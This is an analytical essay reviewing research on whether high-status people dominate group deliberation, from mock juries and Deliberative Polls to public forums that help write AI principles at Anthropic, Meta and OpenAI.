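Researchers need a private measure taken after the discussion, like the caretaker's ballot, to tell whether people changed their minds or only yielded in public. *A Jury of One* draws on a survey of about 3,500 real jurors, who gave their own verdict preferences after the trial. More than a third would have voted against their jury's decision if the choice had been theirs alone. A group's unanimous answer can therefore hide much disagreement, though this figure does not show whether the people who gave way had lower status.

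Even when people change their minds privately, they may have either learned something or yielded to rank. Researchers can separate these by having different speakers say the same words. If listeners change their views more when the speaker is a surgeon than when the speaker is a bus driver, the difference is due to the speaker. The test is most informative when the speaker's status has no bearing on the question, since trusting a surgeon about drug interactions can be sensible.

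Asking people why they changed their minds is less reliable. In an appendix to their study of mock juries, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2023) cite a 1981 finding by Margaret Lee and Richard Ofshe that people more often attributed a speaker's persuasiveness to the quality of the argument when the speaker had a high-status occupation. A participant who sincerely says "she made a good point" may still be responding to the speaker's job. The appendix also cites a 2006 study in which jurors, especially lower-class ones, were far more likely to see upper-class jurors as influential.

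### The same words from different speakers

In *Discursive Inequity and the Internal Exclusion of Women Speakers*, Beauvais (2021) changed only the speaker and found that identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who seemed female than from one who seemed male. The quality of the arguments cannot explain this difference. But the authority people grant an argument is only indirect evidence of whether it changes their own answers.

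An experiment on anger comes closer to measuring influence. *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence* (2016) describes mock jurors who exchanged messages with people they believed were fellow jurors. As ASU News explains in *Study shows angry men gain influence and angry women lose influence*, the messages were scripted so that four jurors agreed with the participant and one held out. The holdout had a clearly male or female user name and made essentially the same arguments in an angry, fearful or neutral tone. Participants reported their confidence in their verdict throughout the exchange. They came to doubt their verdict when a male holdout was angry but became surer of it when a female holdout was.

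These confidence ratings suggest that participants' private opinions changed, and because the arguments were matched, the men cannot simply have argued better. The practical effect was small, since only 7 per cent of participants changed their verdict. But each participant had four apparent allies against a lone dissenter, which made changing less likely. The same loss of confidence might matter more in an evenly split group.

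### Leaders and dissenters in groups that must agree

In 2004 the island nation of São Tomé and Príncipe held a national forum in which groups across the country discussed economic policy. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu, who helped to organise it, reported in 2006 that in many cases who led the discussion accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers. Leaders were assigned to groups at random, so it is unlikely that they just happened to get groups that already agreed with them.

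This looks like deference to status, since the leaders were well educated and many participants were not, but it could also have come from the leader's role. Whoever runs a discussion can choose which point to take up next, explain the options in a particular way, or decide when the group has agreed. The experiment did not vary these things separately, and a group's answer does not show what its members thought privately.

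*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, by Karpowitz and colleagues, analyses both private opinions and group decisions from an older experiment that randomly assigned 2,694 people in Phoenix, Arizona, to 449 six-person mock juries. Each jury decided how harshly to punish a company that had injured someone, on a scale from 0 to 8, and how much it should pay in punitive damages. Jurors of colour tended to favour harsher punishment. If these jurors had influence, juries with more of them should have been harsher.

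Between the two rounds of discussion, jurors privately recorded their own preferences. Both white jurors and jurors of colour wanted harsher punishment when they sat with more people of colour, but the unanimous verdicts were no harsher. *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a post by the researchers on the Journal of Politics blog, explains that jurors whose views were far from the rest of their group struggled to move the verdict. This disadvantage was about 50 per cent larger for jurors of colour than for white jurors who differed just as much.

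In this study, jurors of colour changed other jurors' minds, including those of white jurors, but this influence did not carry through to the verdict. The usual worry, that people agree in public while disagreeing in private, is therefore only part of the problem. Here a private ballot would have recorded influence that the group's decision did not reflect.

The experiment does not show why white dissenters did better. They may have spoken earlier or repeated their preferred verdict more often, which the researchers were checking in the transcripts. Other jurors may also have given the same arguments more credit when a white juror made them. The sample was 85 per cent white, so few juries had a majority of people of colour.

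The experiments that can separate learning from yielding to rank rely on scripted arguments, while the studies of real discussion leave the two mixed together:

| Study | Can it tell public yielding from private change? | Can it tell learning from yielding to rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Cornwell and Hans | No, it covers participation only | No |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | No, it covers speech and replies | No |
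| Drisdelle | No, it compares first rankings with the team's | Only partly, using an answer key |
| Gerber and colleagues | Partly, since participants also gave private opinions | No |
| Beauvais | No, it covers the authority of an argument | Yes, the words were identical |
| *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence* | Yes, through private confidence ratings | Yes, the arguments were matched |
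| Humphreys and colleagues | No, it covers group answers | No |
| Karpowitz and colleagues | Yes, it has private preferences and verdicts | No |

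## Does the group's answer follow its high-status members?

Experiments with scripted arguments can test whether a speaker's rank changes minds, but they don't measure a real group's final answer. Researchers can study that answer by recording each member's view before a discussion and comparing those views with the group's average afterwards. This method shows less about who persuaded whom, but its results may matter more to an AI developer because the group's answer is what goes into the model.

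### When extra influence changes the rule

Suppose ten people rate a proposed rule that a chatbot must never suggest a dose of medicine. They use a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and the developer will adopt the rule if the group's answer is at least 6. The four high-status members average 8 and the other six average 4. If everyone has equal influence, the answer is the plain mean:

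(4 × 8 + 6 × 4) / 10 = 5.6

The rule fails. Now suppose each high-status member counts twice as much as each of the others:

(2 × 4 × 8 + 6 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 6) = 88 / 14 ≈ 6.3

The rule now passes, although nobody's opening view has changed. Each high-status member's influence weight has risen from one tenth to one seventh, and everyone else's has fallen to one fourteenth. Even a ratio of 1.5 to 1 would have been enough to reach the threshold of 6. With a threshold of 5 or 7, doubling the weights would have made no difference, so uneven influence matters most when a group is close to the threshold. Here the unequal weights arise from the discussion and nobody announces them, but an organiser can also set them openly through the voting rule.

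### An index of domination

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define domination as movement of a group's average view toward the starting view of its socially advantaged members. Their index is:

D = (M₂ − M₁) × R

M₁ and M₂ are the group's average before and after discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. A positive D means the group moved toward the advantaged members, and a negative D means it moved away from them ("opposition").

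On the six-person call about medical advice, the surgeon opened at 1 out of 10 and the group's average was 6. In this example, only the surgeon counts as advantaged. If private ballots after the call average 5, the group has moved from 0.6 to 0.5. The surgeon started below the average, so D = (−0.1) × (−1) = +0.1. If the ballots average 7 instead, D is −0.1.

The index uses only the direction of the advantaged members' view. A group that starts at 0.6, with advantaged members at 0.7, and finishes at 0.9 therefore scores +0.3, even though it is now further from where those members began. D also counts all movement, whatever caused it. If an expert's talk brought everyone on the call down to 5, the score would be the same as if they had all deferred to the surgeon.

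Luskin and colleagues also split the index into what each side did:

D = d × M_d + (1 − d) × M_a

Here d is the share of members who are less advantaged. M_d is how far those members moved toward the advantaged side, and M_a is how far the advantaged moved in the same direction, so M_a is negative when the advantaged move toward the less advantaged side. In one of the paper's examples, the less advantaged are a fifth of the group and move by 0.4, while the advantaged move by 0.2 the other way. D is then −0.08, because there are enough advantaged members for their smaller move to outweigh the larger one.

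Anyone interested in which side yielded more would find that misleading, and the paper offers two variants:

- D′ = ½ (M_d + M_a) ignores the sizes of the two sides. In the example it is +0.1, because the less advantaged moved further.
- D″ = ½ (M_d − M_a) asks whether the less advantaged moved further in the advantaged direction than the advantaged themselves did. In the example it is +0.3. The paper multiplies this by an extra sign term, but that term contradicts one of its own worked examples.

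D″ is half the amount by which the gap between the sides shrank, so it is positive even when only the advantaged move. D′ is therefore the better measure of which side moved toward the other. Luskin and colleagues prefer the original D because they care about the effect on the whole group's view, which is also what a developer receives.

### Results from 21 Deliberative Polls

They applied the index to 21 Deliberative Polls held between 1994 and 2009, mostly in Britain and the United States, on subjects from crime to health care. The polls' 372 small groups each discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. "Advantaged" meant being a man, having more education than the median participant, having a higher income than the median, or all three.

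| Advantage | Mean D (0–1 scale) | Pairs that moved toward the advantaged | How far the less advantaged moved toward the advantaged | How far the advantaged moved toward the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.008 | 46.4% | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| Education | −0.013 | 44.7% | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Income | 0.000 | 48.5% | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| All three | −0.015 | 46.6% | 0.066 | 0.031 |

These averages are tiny. A group of twenty would score −0.015 if three members each moved a tenth of the scale away from the advantaged side. For gender, the mean is slightly positive although fewer than half the pairs moved toward men, so the moves toward men must have been larger on average than the moves away. People still changed their views. The average participant's view on an issue changed by about 0.20, and the average group's by about 0.09.

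On each single characteristic, the two sides moved toward each other and the advantaged moved further. The bottom row looks different, but its figures are hard to reconcile. Just over 80 per cent of participants lacked at least one of the three advantages. If they moved 0.066 toward those with all three, who moved 0.031 toward them, mean D should be around +0.05 instead of −0.015. Differences in group make-up could explain some of this discrepancy but probably not all, so the last two figures in that row deserve little weight.

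Some of the coming together is probably survey noise. A person who happens to tick an unusually high number one week will tend to tick a lower one the next, even without talking to anyone. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured this pull toward the middle in later Deliberative Polls, including one that Meta held on generative AI in 2023. Their measure was the correlation between a person's starting view and later change, with the sign reversed. It was nearly as high for a control group who only answered the survey twice (0.526) as for people who deliberated (0.564). Noise of this kind should mostly cancel out in D, provided both sides answer equally erratically, but it inflates the last two columns of the table.

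An earlier test by Siu covered 99 groups in five American polls and found slightly more movement toward the advantaged. Groups moved toward men in 51.5 per cent of cases, toward the better-educated in 54.2, toward higher earners in 52.6 and toward white participants in 48.4. The share moving toward the better-educated varied most between polls, from 44.8 to 71.4 per cent. These five polls appear to be among the 21, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

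### A poll in which men spoke longer

Siu found no significant difference between men and women in speaking time, words or number of statements, so those polls could not show what happens when advantaged members talk more. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed a later poll that could. Shaping Our Future, an online Deliberative Poll held in May 2021, brought together 664 young American adults to discuss electoral reform on the first day, and a climate jobs programme and economic inequality on the second. Software moderated the groups, which had about ten members each.

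Kim measured how long people spoke, how many turns they took, and how many of their contributions gave a relevant argument for or against the proposal. The table gives the estimated gaps on the first and second days. The education column compares people who had at least a bachelor's degree with people still studying for one.

| Measure | Men compared with others | White participants compared with others | Graduates compared with undergraduates |
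|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking time | +34%, then +54% | +22%, then +27% | +30%, then +54% |
| Turns | +27%, then +33% | +22%, then +24% | +28%, then +42% |
| Contributions with an argument | +19%, then +33% | +24%, then +22% | +20%, then +37% |

On the first day, participants with less education than the undergraduates had almost four times the undergraduates' odds of saying nothing. But on the second day, the less educated participants who spoke talked 26 per cent longer than the undergraduates and made 20 per cent more contributions with an argument. Kim also scored how formal and analytical people's language was. Men scored higher on both days, and the least educated group scored lower on the first day.

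The margins of error in Kim's model are too narrow because it treats each second of speech almost as a separate random event. Speaking time varied widely between people, with a standard deviation about as large as the average of three and a half minutes. A rough calculation from that spread puts men's extra speaking time on the first day between 13 and 58 per cent. Even the low end of that range is a real gap, but gender, race and education together explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in speaking time.

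Kim then applied the domination test to 460 group-issue pairs, using eleven definitions of advantage. The share of pairs that moved toward the advantaged ranged from 48 per cent, for people educated beyond an associate's degree, to 58 per cent, for white men with the most education. For men as a whole it was 55 per cent. (In two rows of the published table, the percentages do not match the counts beside them and appear to be swapped. The counts are probably what is in the wrong place, since the rows for men with more education cover more groups than the rows for a broader category of men. The overall range is unaffected.)

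Kim reasonably interprets these results as showing no consistent domination, but ten of the eleven shares were above half, whereas all four in the older polls were below half. If the pairs were independent, a share as far from half as the one for men would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. They are not independent, because each group discussed several proposals and all the groups heard the same experts. The eleven definitions also overlap heavily. The results are therefore only weak evidence for or against a tilt toward men.

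Kim also tested for pressure from vocal members, defined as the top quarter of each group on a combined measure of talking time, turns, arguments and formal language. Kim examined whether other members' final views depended on how far their initial views were from those of the vocal members, and detected no effect on six of the eight proposals. On ranked-choice voting, people moved closer to the vocal members. On giving vulnerable communities priority in the climate programme, greater pressure went with less support for the proposal. Less-educated participants seemed to resist the vocal members on one proposal and follow them on two others. Kim estimated 40 effects of pressure, including those for particular kinds of participant. Six were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance, but they pointed in different directions.

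Changes in opinion did track what people said in the groups. In the same poll, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate each of 6,232 statements from 0 to 2 by whether it opposed or supported the proposal. Each extra point of average support in a group went with a shift of 1.6 points in the group's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a shift of 1.2 points among members who had said nothing on the subject. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes, but no stronger where they introduced new ideas. This does not prove that the discussion changed anyone's mind, because people whom the briefing papers had already persuaded would also have voiced more support.

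Both sets of results can be true if the men used their extra time to say much the same things as everyone else. A group could then follow what it heard without moving toward men in particular. Kim's sample may have made such agreement more likely. Organisers recruited participants mainly through 35 colleges and universities, and about three quarters had or were studying for at least a bachelor's degree. This convenience sample does not represent young Americans. A panel with a wider spread of ages and occupations might have had more disagreement between high- and low-status members.

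### How much "about half" rules out

The share of groups that move toward their advantaged members can be near 50 per cent even when those members have quite strong influence. Suppose a group has equal numbers of advantaged and less advantaged members, and the two sides start 0.1 apart. If each advantaged member has twice the influence of each of the others, the weighted average is only 0.017 closer to the advantaged side than the plain average. In the 21 polls, a typical group moved by about 0.09 for all sorts of reasons. Assuming those other movements were random, doubled influence would raise the share from 50 per cent to only about 56, or about 53 if the two sides started 0.05 apart.

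Kim's 55 per cent for men is therefore close to both chance (50 per cent) and the 56 per cent that double influence would produce. The older polls are more informative because they include 2,601 pairs. The margins of error on their shares are between two and four percentage points, so a true figure of 56 would have been hard to miss. The polls are good evidence against advantaged members regularly having double influence, at least where the sides start a tenth of the scale or more apart.

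These results are weaker evidence about any one topic. The size of D for a pair is how far that group's average moved, so a typical pair scored about 0.09 in one direction or the other. The mean is near zero because positive and negative scores cancel. This matters if the direction is related to status. Groups might follow men on defence and resist them on child care, for example, and the average over 139 issues would look the same. Luskin and colleagues list the variation between groups and issues as a question still to be explained. A developer who convenes a panel to write one rule about medical advice needs evidence about that topic, which the average doesn't provide.

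Status affects a discussion only when members notice it, and people in a Deliberative Poll may have little idea who earns more than the median. Four of the five polls that Siu studied were voice-only. The result for income may therefore be a weak test of status. Neither study measured the effect of a visible title such as the surgeon's.

A high score would not have proved deference either, since the group might have learned something from its advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues expect groups that weigh arguments honestly to move toward the advantaged about half the time, and groups under social pressure to do so much more often, so they treat shares near half as a sign of good deliberation. This assumes that the outside forces shaping people's opening views roughly balance. If better-educated members tended to start with better information, a group weighing the merits ought to move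 toward them more than half the time. The 44.7 per cent for education might then mean that groups undervalued what those members knew.

The paper itself suggests that inequality in the wider society had already pulled everyone toward the views of the advantaged, and that discussion undid a little of this. It warns against taking such a faint pattern seriously. Choosing between the explanations would require knowing what people would think with unlimited time and information, which nobody can observe directly.

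*Deliberative Distortions?* and its critics agree that opening views are not neutral. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* argues that the concepts and interpretations people bring to a debate can disproportionately reflect advantaged groups, even when the rules of discussion are fair. If all six people on the call already think of medical advice as a question of clinical risk, they had adopted the surgeon's framing before anyone spoke. D would not detect this influence because it measures change from the opening views.

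Most of this evidence also comes from people close to Deliberative Polling. James Fishkin, one of the four researchers behind the 21-poll study, developed the method. Kim, like Siu, is at Stanford, whose Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied the data for the 2021 study. These ties are not a reason to dismiss the results, since the index is simple and Luskin and colleagues have published data that others can use to check it. But so far there is little sign that outsiders have run the same test on their own polls.

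### Using random seating to measure persuasion

A better test would separate the influence of other members from survey noise and the influence of experts. Esterling, Fung and Lee developed a method for this using town hall meetings about the US federal budget, held on one day in June 2010. The organisers randomly assigned nearly 3,000 participants in 19 cities to tables of about ten, and participants answered the same six policy questions before and after the meetings.

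The method divides each answer into three parts:

answer = θ + ζ + ε

θ is the person's general position from left to right, ζ is anything particular to their view of that policy, and ε is noise. Persuasion means a change in θ or ζ that comes from the people at the table. A single participant who goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" may have been persuaded or may just have ticked a different box. But if people who happened to sit with conservatives shift to the right more than similar people who happened to sit with liberals, careless ticking cannot be the reason. Nor can the briefing material, because every table had it.

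Participants moved toward the general left–right position of their tablemates. Liberals did not become especially liberal among other liberals, and the same was true of conservatives. On most individual policies, people at the same table also shifted together by more than their general positions could explain. The same pattern appeared in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

Esterling, Fung and Lee argue that people were not merely conforming, because they filled in the final survey privately. This makes it unlikely that they were only pretending to agree, but they may still have privately deferred to others. The moderator at each table may also have caused the shared shifts on particular policies. The organisers had trained moderators to stay out of the substance, but in São Tomé and Príncipe discussion leaders had a large effect on their groups' answers. The finding about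 left–right position is safer because it depends on who sat at each table, which was decided at random beforehand.

The model does not include status, but researchers could add it with a small change. For each participant, they could total the starting views of high-status tablemates and, separately, those of the other tablemates. Suppose an extra point in the first total moves the participant by 0.06 points and an extra point in the second moves them by 0.03. High-status members would then have twice the influence weight of the others. This comparison does not depend on whether groups overall moved toward the advantaged or away from them, so it would avoid much of the cancelling that affects D. It would still not show whether people responded to rank or to better arguments.

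Deliberative Polls also assign people to groups at random, so researchers could run this analysis on the 2,601 pairs. The result would measure members' relative influence more directly than any share near 50 per cent does.

### Groups that have to agree

Luskin and colleagues do not claim that their result covers every kind of discussion. They write that other designs do sometimes produce strong and regular domination, and they point to three features of Deliberative Polls that may prevent it:

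- Participants never have to reach a joint decision, so nobody has to give way for the group to finish.
- Organisers discourage people from announcing which policy they favour and do not allow shows of hands, which keeps members from seeing where the majority or the most respected person stands.
- Random sampling and random assignment produce mixed groups, in which more kinds of information are likely to come up.

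They offer these as likely reasons but did not test them separately. The Phoenix mock juries suggest that the first reason matters, because jurors of colour influenced private preferences there but not the unanimous verdicts.

The result from the 21 polls carries over most easily to AI forums that use the same method and end in private questionnaires, such as Meta's. It carries over much less easily to two annotators who must agree on one label, or to a panel that must produce one text. If the members of these groups disagree, someone has to yield, and the polls provide no evidence about who would.

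An experiment could test whether a group's answer follows its high-status members. Organisers could randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same briefing on the same proposed rule, and ask half the groups to agree on an answer while the other half only fill in questionnaires. Everyone would record a private view at the end. If the agreed answers were closer to the high-status members' starting views than the average private views were, the need to agree would be giving those members extra weight.

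## Public processes that write principles for AI

In three of the best-known attempts to let the public shape an AI model's principles, participants do not have to agree on a text. For Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, Huang and colleagues had Americans vote on one another's written statements. In the Community Forums that Meta holds with Stanford, people discuss proposals by video and then answer a private survey. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people individually ranked chatbot answers. Staff still have to turn the results into rules, and they usually do have to agree with one another, so status may have more influence among them than among the participants.

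| Step | Collective Constitutional AI | Meta's October 2023 forum | OpenAI's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| What they saw of one another | Short written statements | Faces, voices and introductions, in groups of about ten | Nothing |
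| Who set the agenda | Researchers wrote 21 opening statements and participants added more | Meta chose the topic, and participants discussed 38 ready-made proposals | OpenAI chose the questions and the answers to rank |
| How they gave their views | Votes to agree, disagree or pass | Private surveys before and after | Rankings with written reasons |
| Who turned views into rules | The researchers | Meta's product and policy teams | OpenAI staff, with help from AI models |
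| Published measures of status effects | None | Opinion gaps between kinds of participant | None |

### Who wrote the public's constitution

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI matched American adults on age, gender, income and region. They also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues added this screen because pilot runs without it attracted spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT by March 2023, but knowing of a product is a much weaker requirement than both reading and talking about it. The screen prevents people who follow AI from outranking people who don't, but it does so by excluding the second group.

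Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each (the paper gives 34). They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They wrote just over one statement each on average, but the average doesn't show whether most people wrote one or a few people wrote dozens. Because each voter saw only part of the pool, someone who wrote many statements could have influence much as a talkative member does in a meeting. Huang and colleagues have published anonymised data that may let others work out how many statements each person wrote.

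The researchers then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. They dropped duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything "too badly phrased to be understood". Most of these removals were probably no loss, but the last category likely affected people who find writing difficult, and no moderator asked them what they meant. The researchers also removed ideas that their training method could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This was technically sensible, but the public had no part in the decision.

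The researchers then kept the statements with the broadest support across two opinion groups that software had found in the votes, stopping at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. Three people merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. Ten statements about bias and balance, for example, became four principles. Merging limits the influence a prolific writer can gain by repetition, but it also means that an idea many people wrote may count no more than an idea from one person.

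The 21 opening statements had more influence than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues wrote them as examples and thought they were unlikely to have made a material difference because the pool held 275 statements. But the published lists show that at least nine of the 21 were among the statements behind the final principles, word for word or nearly so, including one that the AI should be "as helpful to the user as possible". Anthropic's existing constitution had inspired five of those nine. Participants may have sincerely agreed with all nine, and some wrote similar statements themselves, but they could vote only on the statements they were shown, some of which came from the developer. Running the process again with different opening statements would show how much this mattered.

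About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and found that the model trained on the public one showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored about the same in language and maths.

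The researchers identified participants only by random numbers and chose not to break the results down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid appearing to speak for any group. This anonymity made deference difficult, but it also makes it unclear whether graduates' statements passed moderation more often, or received more votes, than other people's.

### Who was in the video groups

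Participants in Meta's forums can see and hear one another, so the usual status cues are all present. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford platform that hosts the forums. Participants start by introducing themselves, and many presumably mention their jobs. Software manages the speaking queue and enlarges the current speaker's video. In October 2023, participants spent 3,243 person-hours in rooms that were open for 328 hours, so each room held about ten people on average.

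Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people across the four countries. Of these, 5,476 were interested, 3,974 were invited and 1,545 took part in the forum. Of the 393 American participants, 269 had at least some higher education, and only 11 had no more than a primary education.

Chang and colleagues weight the results to match each country's population, so a participant with little schooling counts for more in the published percentages. But weighting doesn't change who else was in that participant's group. An average American group of ten would have had about seven members with some higher education. At most about a quarter of the groups could have included anyone with only primary schooling, and that person would usually have been the only one. They could speak less and defer more than they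 would in a more mixed group, and the weighting would then count their deferential answer more heavily.

Meta chose the topic and the countries for the forum. Each of the 38 proposals came with arguments for and against, and participants could support or oppose a proposal but not add one to the final survey. They could raise other ideas in discussion. Meta receives the main themes of the discussions along with the survey results, and decides what to do with them. As an example of a direct effect, Meta cites a tool that automatically detects speech in public spaces, which it added after an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality.

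### Does using AI give people status?

About 60 per cent of the 2023 participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Suppose the student on the six-person call about medical advice says, "I use it every day for my course." This status cue reveals a characteristic specific to the task, because a regular user presumably knows more about what chatbots do. The student could therefore outrank the surgeon in a discussion about AI. The group might defer to the student about what a chatbot can do, then keep deferring about what it *should* do.

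Using a chatbot is also only a rough sign of understanding one. Chang and colleagues asked participants what kind of data developers use to train large language models. In the United States, 19.5 per cent answered correctly before the event and 24.4 per cent afterwards. In Germany, the share rose from 27.7 to 41.3 per cent. So many participants answered incorrectly that they must have included many regular chatbot users.

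If AI users had extra influence, non-users should have moved toward them. Chang and colleagues compare the two before and after deliberation, and do the same for levels of education:

| Country | Gap between chatbot users and non-users | Gap between levels of education |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Mostly narrowed, largely because non-users moved, but widened on offensive answers | Mostly little change, with a few gaps widening or narrowing sharply |
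| Germany | Mostly narrowed slightly, with movement on both sides | Little change, but slightly wider on humanlike chatbots |
| Spain | Narrowed on the use of past conversations, largely because non-users moved, but widened slightly on offensive answers | Widened on humanlike chatbots, largely because better-educated participants moved |
| United States | Mostly narrowed slightly, with movement on both sides | Mostly little change, but wider on offensive answers and narrower on using local and national perspectives |

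The gaps between users and non-users were largest in the United States. Before deliberation, support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 percentage points higher among American users than among non-users, and support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher. Chang and colleagues conclude that users and non-users generally moved toward each other. That fits the American and German results well, but in Brazil most of the movement came from non-users, as would happen if they were deferring to users.

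Learning would also move non-users toward users' views, and so would trying a chatbot, which many participants did. The share of American participants who had used one rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys. Brazilian non-users moved away from users on whether a chatbot may give offensive answers to people who have been warned, so they evidently did not follow users on everything.

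The education column is much less reliable. The lowest category, primary schooling or less, contained 26 people in Brazil, 11 in the United States and four in Spain. The Spanish figures include a gap of 30 to 40 points on whether chatbots should be predictable, but if one of those four people had answered differently, their share would have moved by 25 points before weighting. Because so few people with little schooling took part, the widening in Spain and the United States is almost worthless as evidence about education and influence.

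Men's and women's views also sometimes diverged. In Brazil, support for humanlike chatbots rose from 59.9 to 62.7 per cent among men and fell from 52.7 to 48.8 per cent among women, so the gap nearly doubled. In Spain, women's views on romantic uses of chatbots moved closer to men's, and the gap shrank from about 19 points to 12. Wide gaps in Spain mostly narrowed while small ones mostly grew, which is roughly what random variation between two surveys would produce.

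National gaps are a poor way to detect influence because they pool all of a country's groups. The forums' organisers could instead calculate the domination index for each group, since the platform keeps transcripts that researchers can match to survey answers, as Kim did for the 2021 poll of young Americans. They could count chatbot use as an advantage, alongside gender and education.

One such study, *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* by Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone, is under way and uses data on speaking, interrupting and voting from the 2023 forum. Only an abstract is public, and it contains no results. Despite its title, the study focuses on whether people who were harder to recruit took part differently. There appear to be no published figures on who spoke most in any of the Meta forums, or on whose views the groups followed.

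### The later forums

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an October 2024 round in which 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The Nigerian and South African groups presumably used English, which many people in both countries learn at school. Fluency would then be a sign of education that other members could hear, and less fluent members might speak less, whatever their opinions.

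In November 2025 several companies shared a forum for the first time. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as taking part. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if the user had to approve each action. A second shared forum was due in 2026. A shared forum makes it harder for one company to choose an agenda that suits only itself, but it does not change who is listened to within the groups.

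Meta held another forum that month, on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 57.9 per cent of its 319 American participants spent no time using AI for work or school. Regular users were a minority, which could make their experience stand out more. Before the forum, participants could also ask a chatbot about the briefing material, and 56.5 per cent did. If the people who used it were those already at ease with chatbots, they would have arrived even better prepared. It might equally have helped newcomers catch up without having to ask a basic question in front of nine strangers. A breakdown of the chatbot's users by earlier AI experience would show which happened.

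### Experts in the plenary

The people with the highest status in a Meta forum are probably the experts. Between discussions, participants question a panel of them. Each member of a small group can submit a question, and the group ranks the questions, suggests improvements and votes for two to put forward. Organisers can then use software to choose a set that represents the questions from all the groups. Voting keeps one confident member from choosing the group's questions alone.

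Meta asks panellists to clarify contested issues, raise new trade-offs and correct misinformation. The platform is deliberately designed not to correct false statements, so the panel is the main place where someone with recognised authority corrects participants' factual errors. This is useful if the student has confidently given everyone wrong information about how chatbots work.

Here too, participants who defer to experts on facts may come to defer to them on values. Organisers try to prevent this by inviting experts who disagree, since participants who hear two credentialed people contradict each other have to make up their own minds. This works only for disagreements that the panellists voice. In 2023 the advisory committee that vetted the briefing material also supplied many of the panellists, and the shared forum in 2025 had a similar overlap. If everyone in that circle overlooks a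 consideration, it will be missing from both the briefing and the panel, and participants may take that as a sign that it doesn't matter.

In all nine countries that took part between 2023 and 2025, more people said after deliberating than before that AI had a positive effect on their lives, which looks like movement toward the industry's view. Among the Americans in 2025, the share rose from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent. But the same Americans became more demanding about specific rules. Support for glasses that record only on the wearer's instruction rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent, and opposition to glasses that start recording on their own rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. These shifts would be unlikely if the participants were merely deferring to technology companies.

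A control group can show that the event as a whole changed opinions, but not how much of the change came from the expert panel. To measure the panel's effect, organisers could let half the participants watch the experts and give the rest the same answers as unsigned text. If those who watched moved closer to the experts on questions of value than those who read, the difference would come from the experts' presence and standing, because both groups would have received the same arguments.

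### Ranking answers alone

Participants in OpenAI's survey never met, so they could not defer to one another. The survey was about the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Without reading the rules, participants saw requests on which people might reasonably disagree and ranked four possible replies to each. They also explained their choices and wrote their own criteria.

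Several inequalities remain even when participants work alone. Everyone had to read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language. Participants reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, so unless OpenAI adjusted for this, the most active person supplied four times as many rankings as the least active. Researchers and AI models also read the written reasons, and may have given more weight to well-phrased ones. Participants with unusual views could express them only by ranking the available replies or writing reasons.

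OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the rules, so the figure may overstate how well the written rules match the public's views. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

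OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns and tested new wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted changes, which a model then checked against participants' stated reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Reading responses this way takes judgement and gives one person a lot of influence over how a thousand people's views are interpreted. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals were right.

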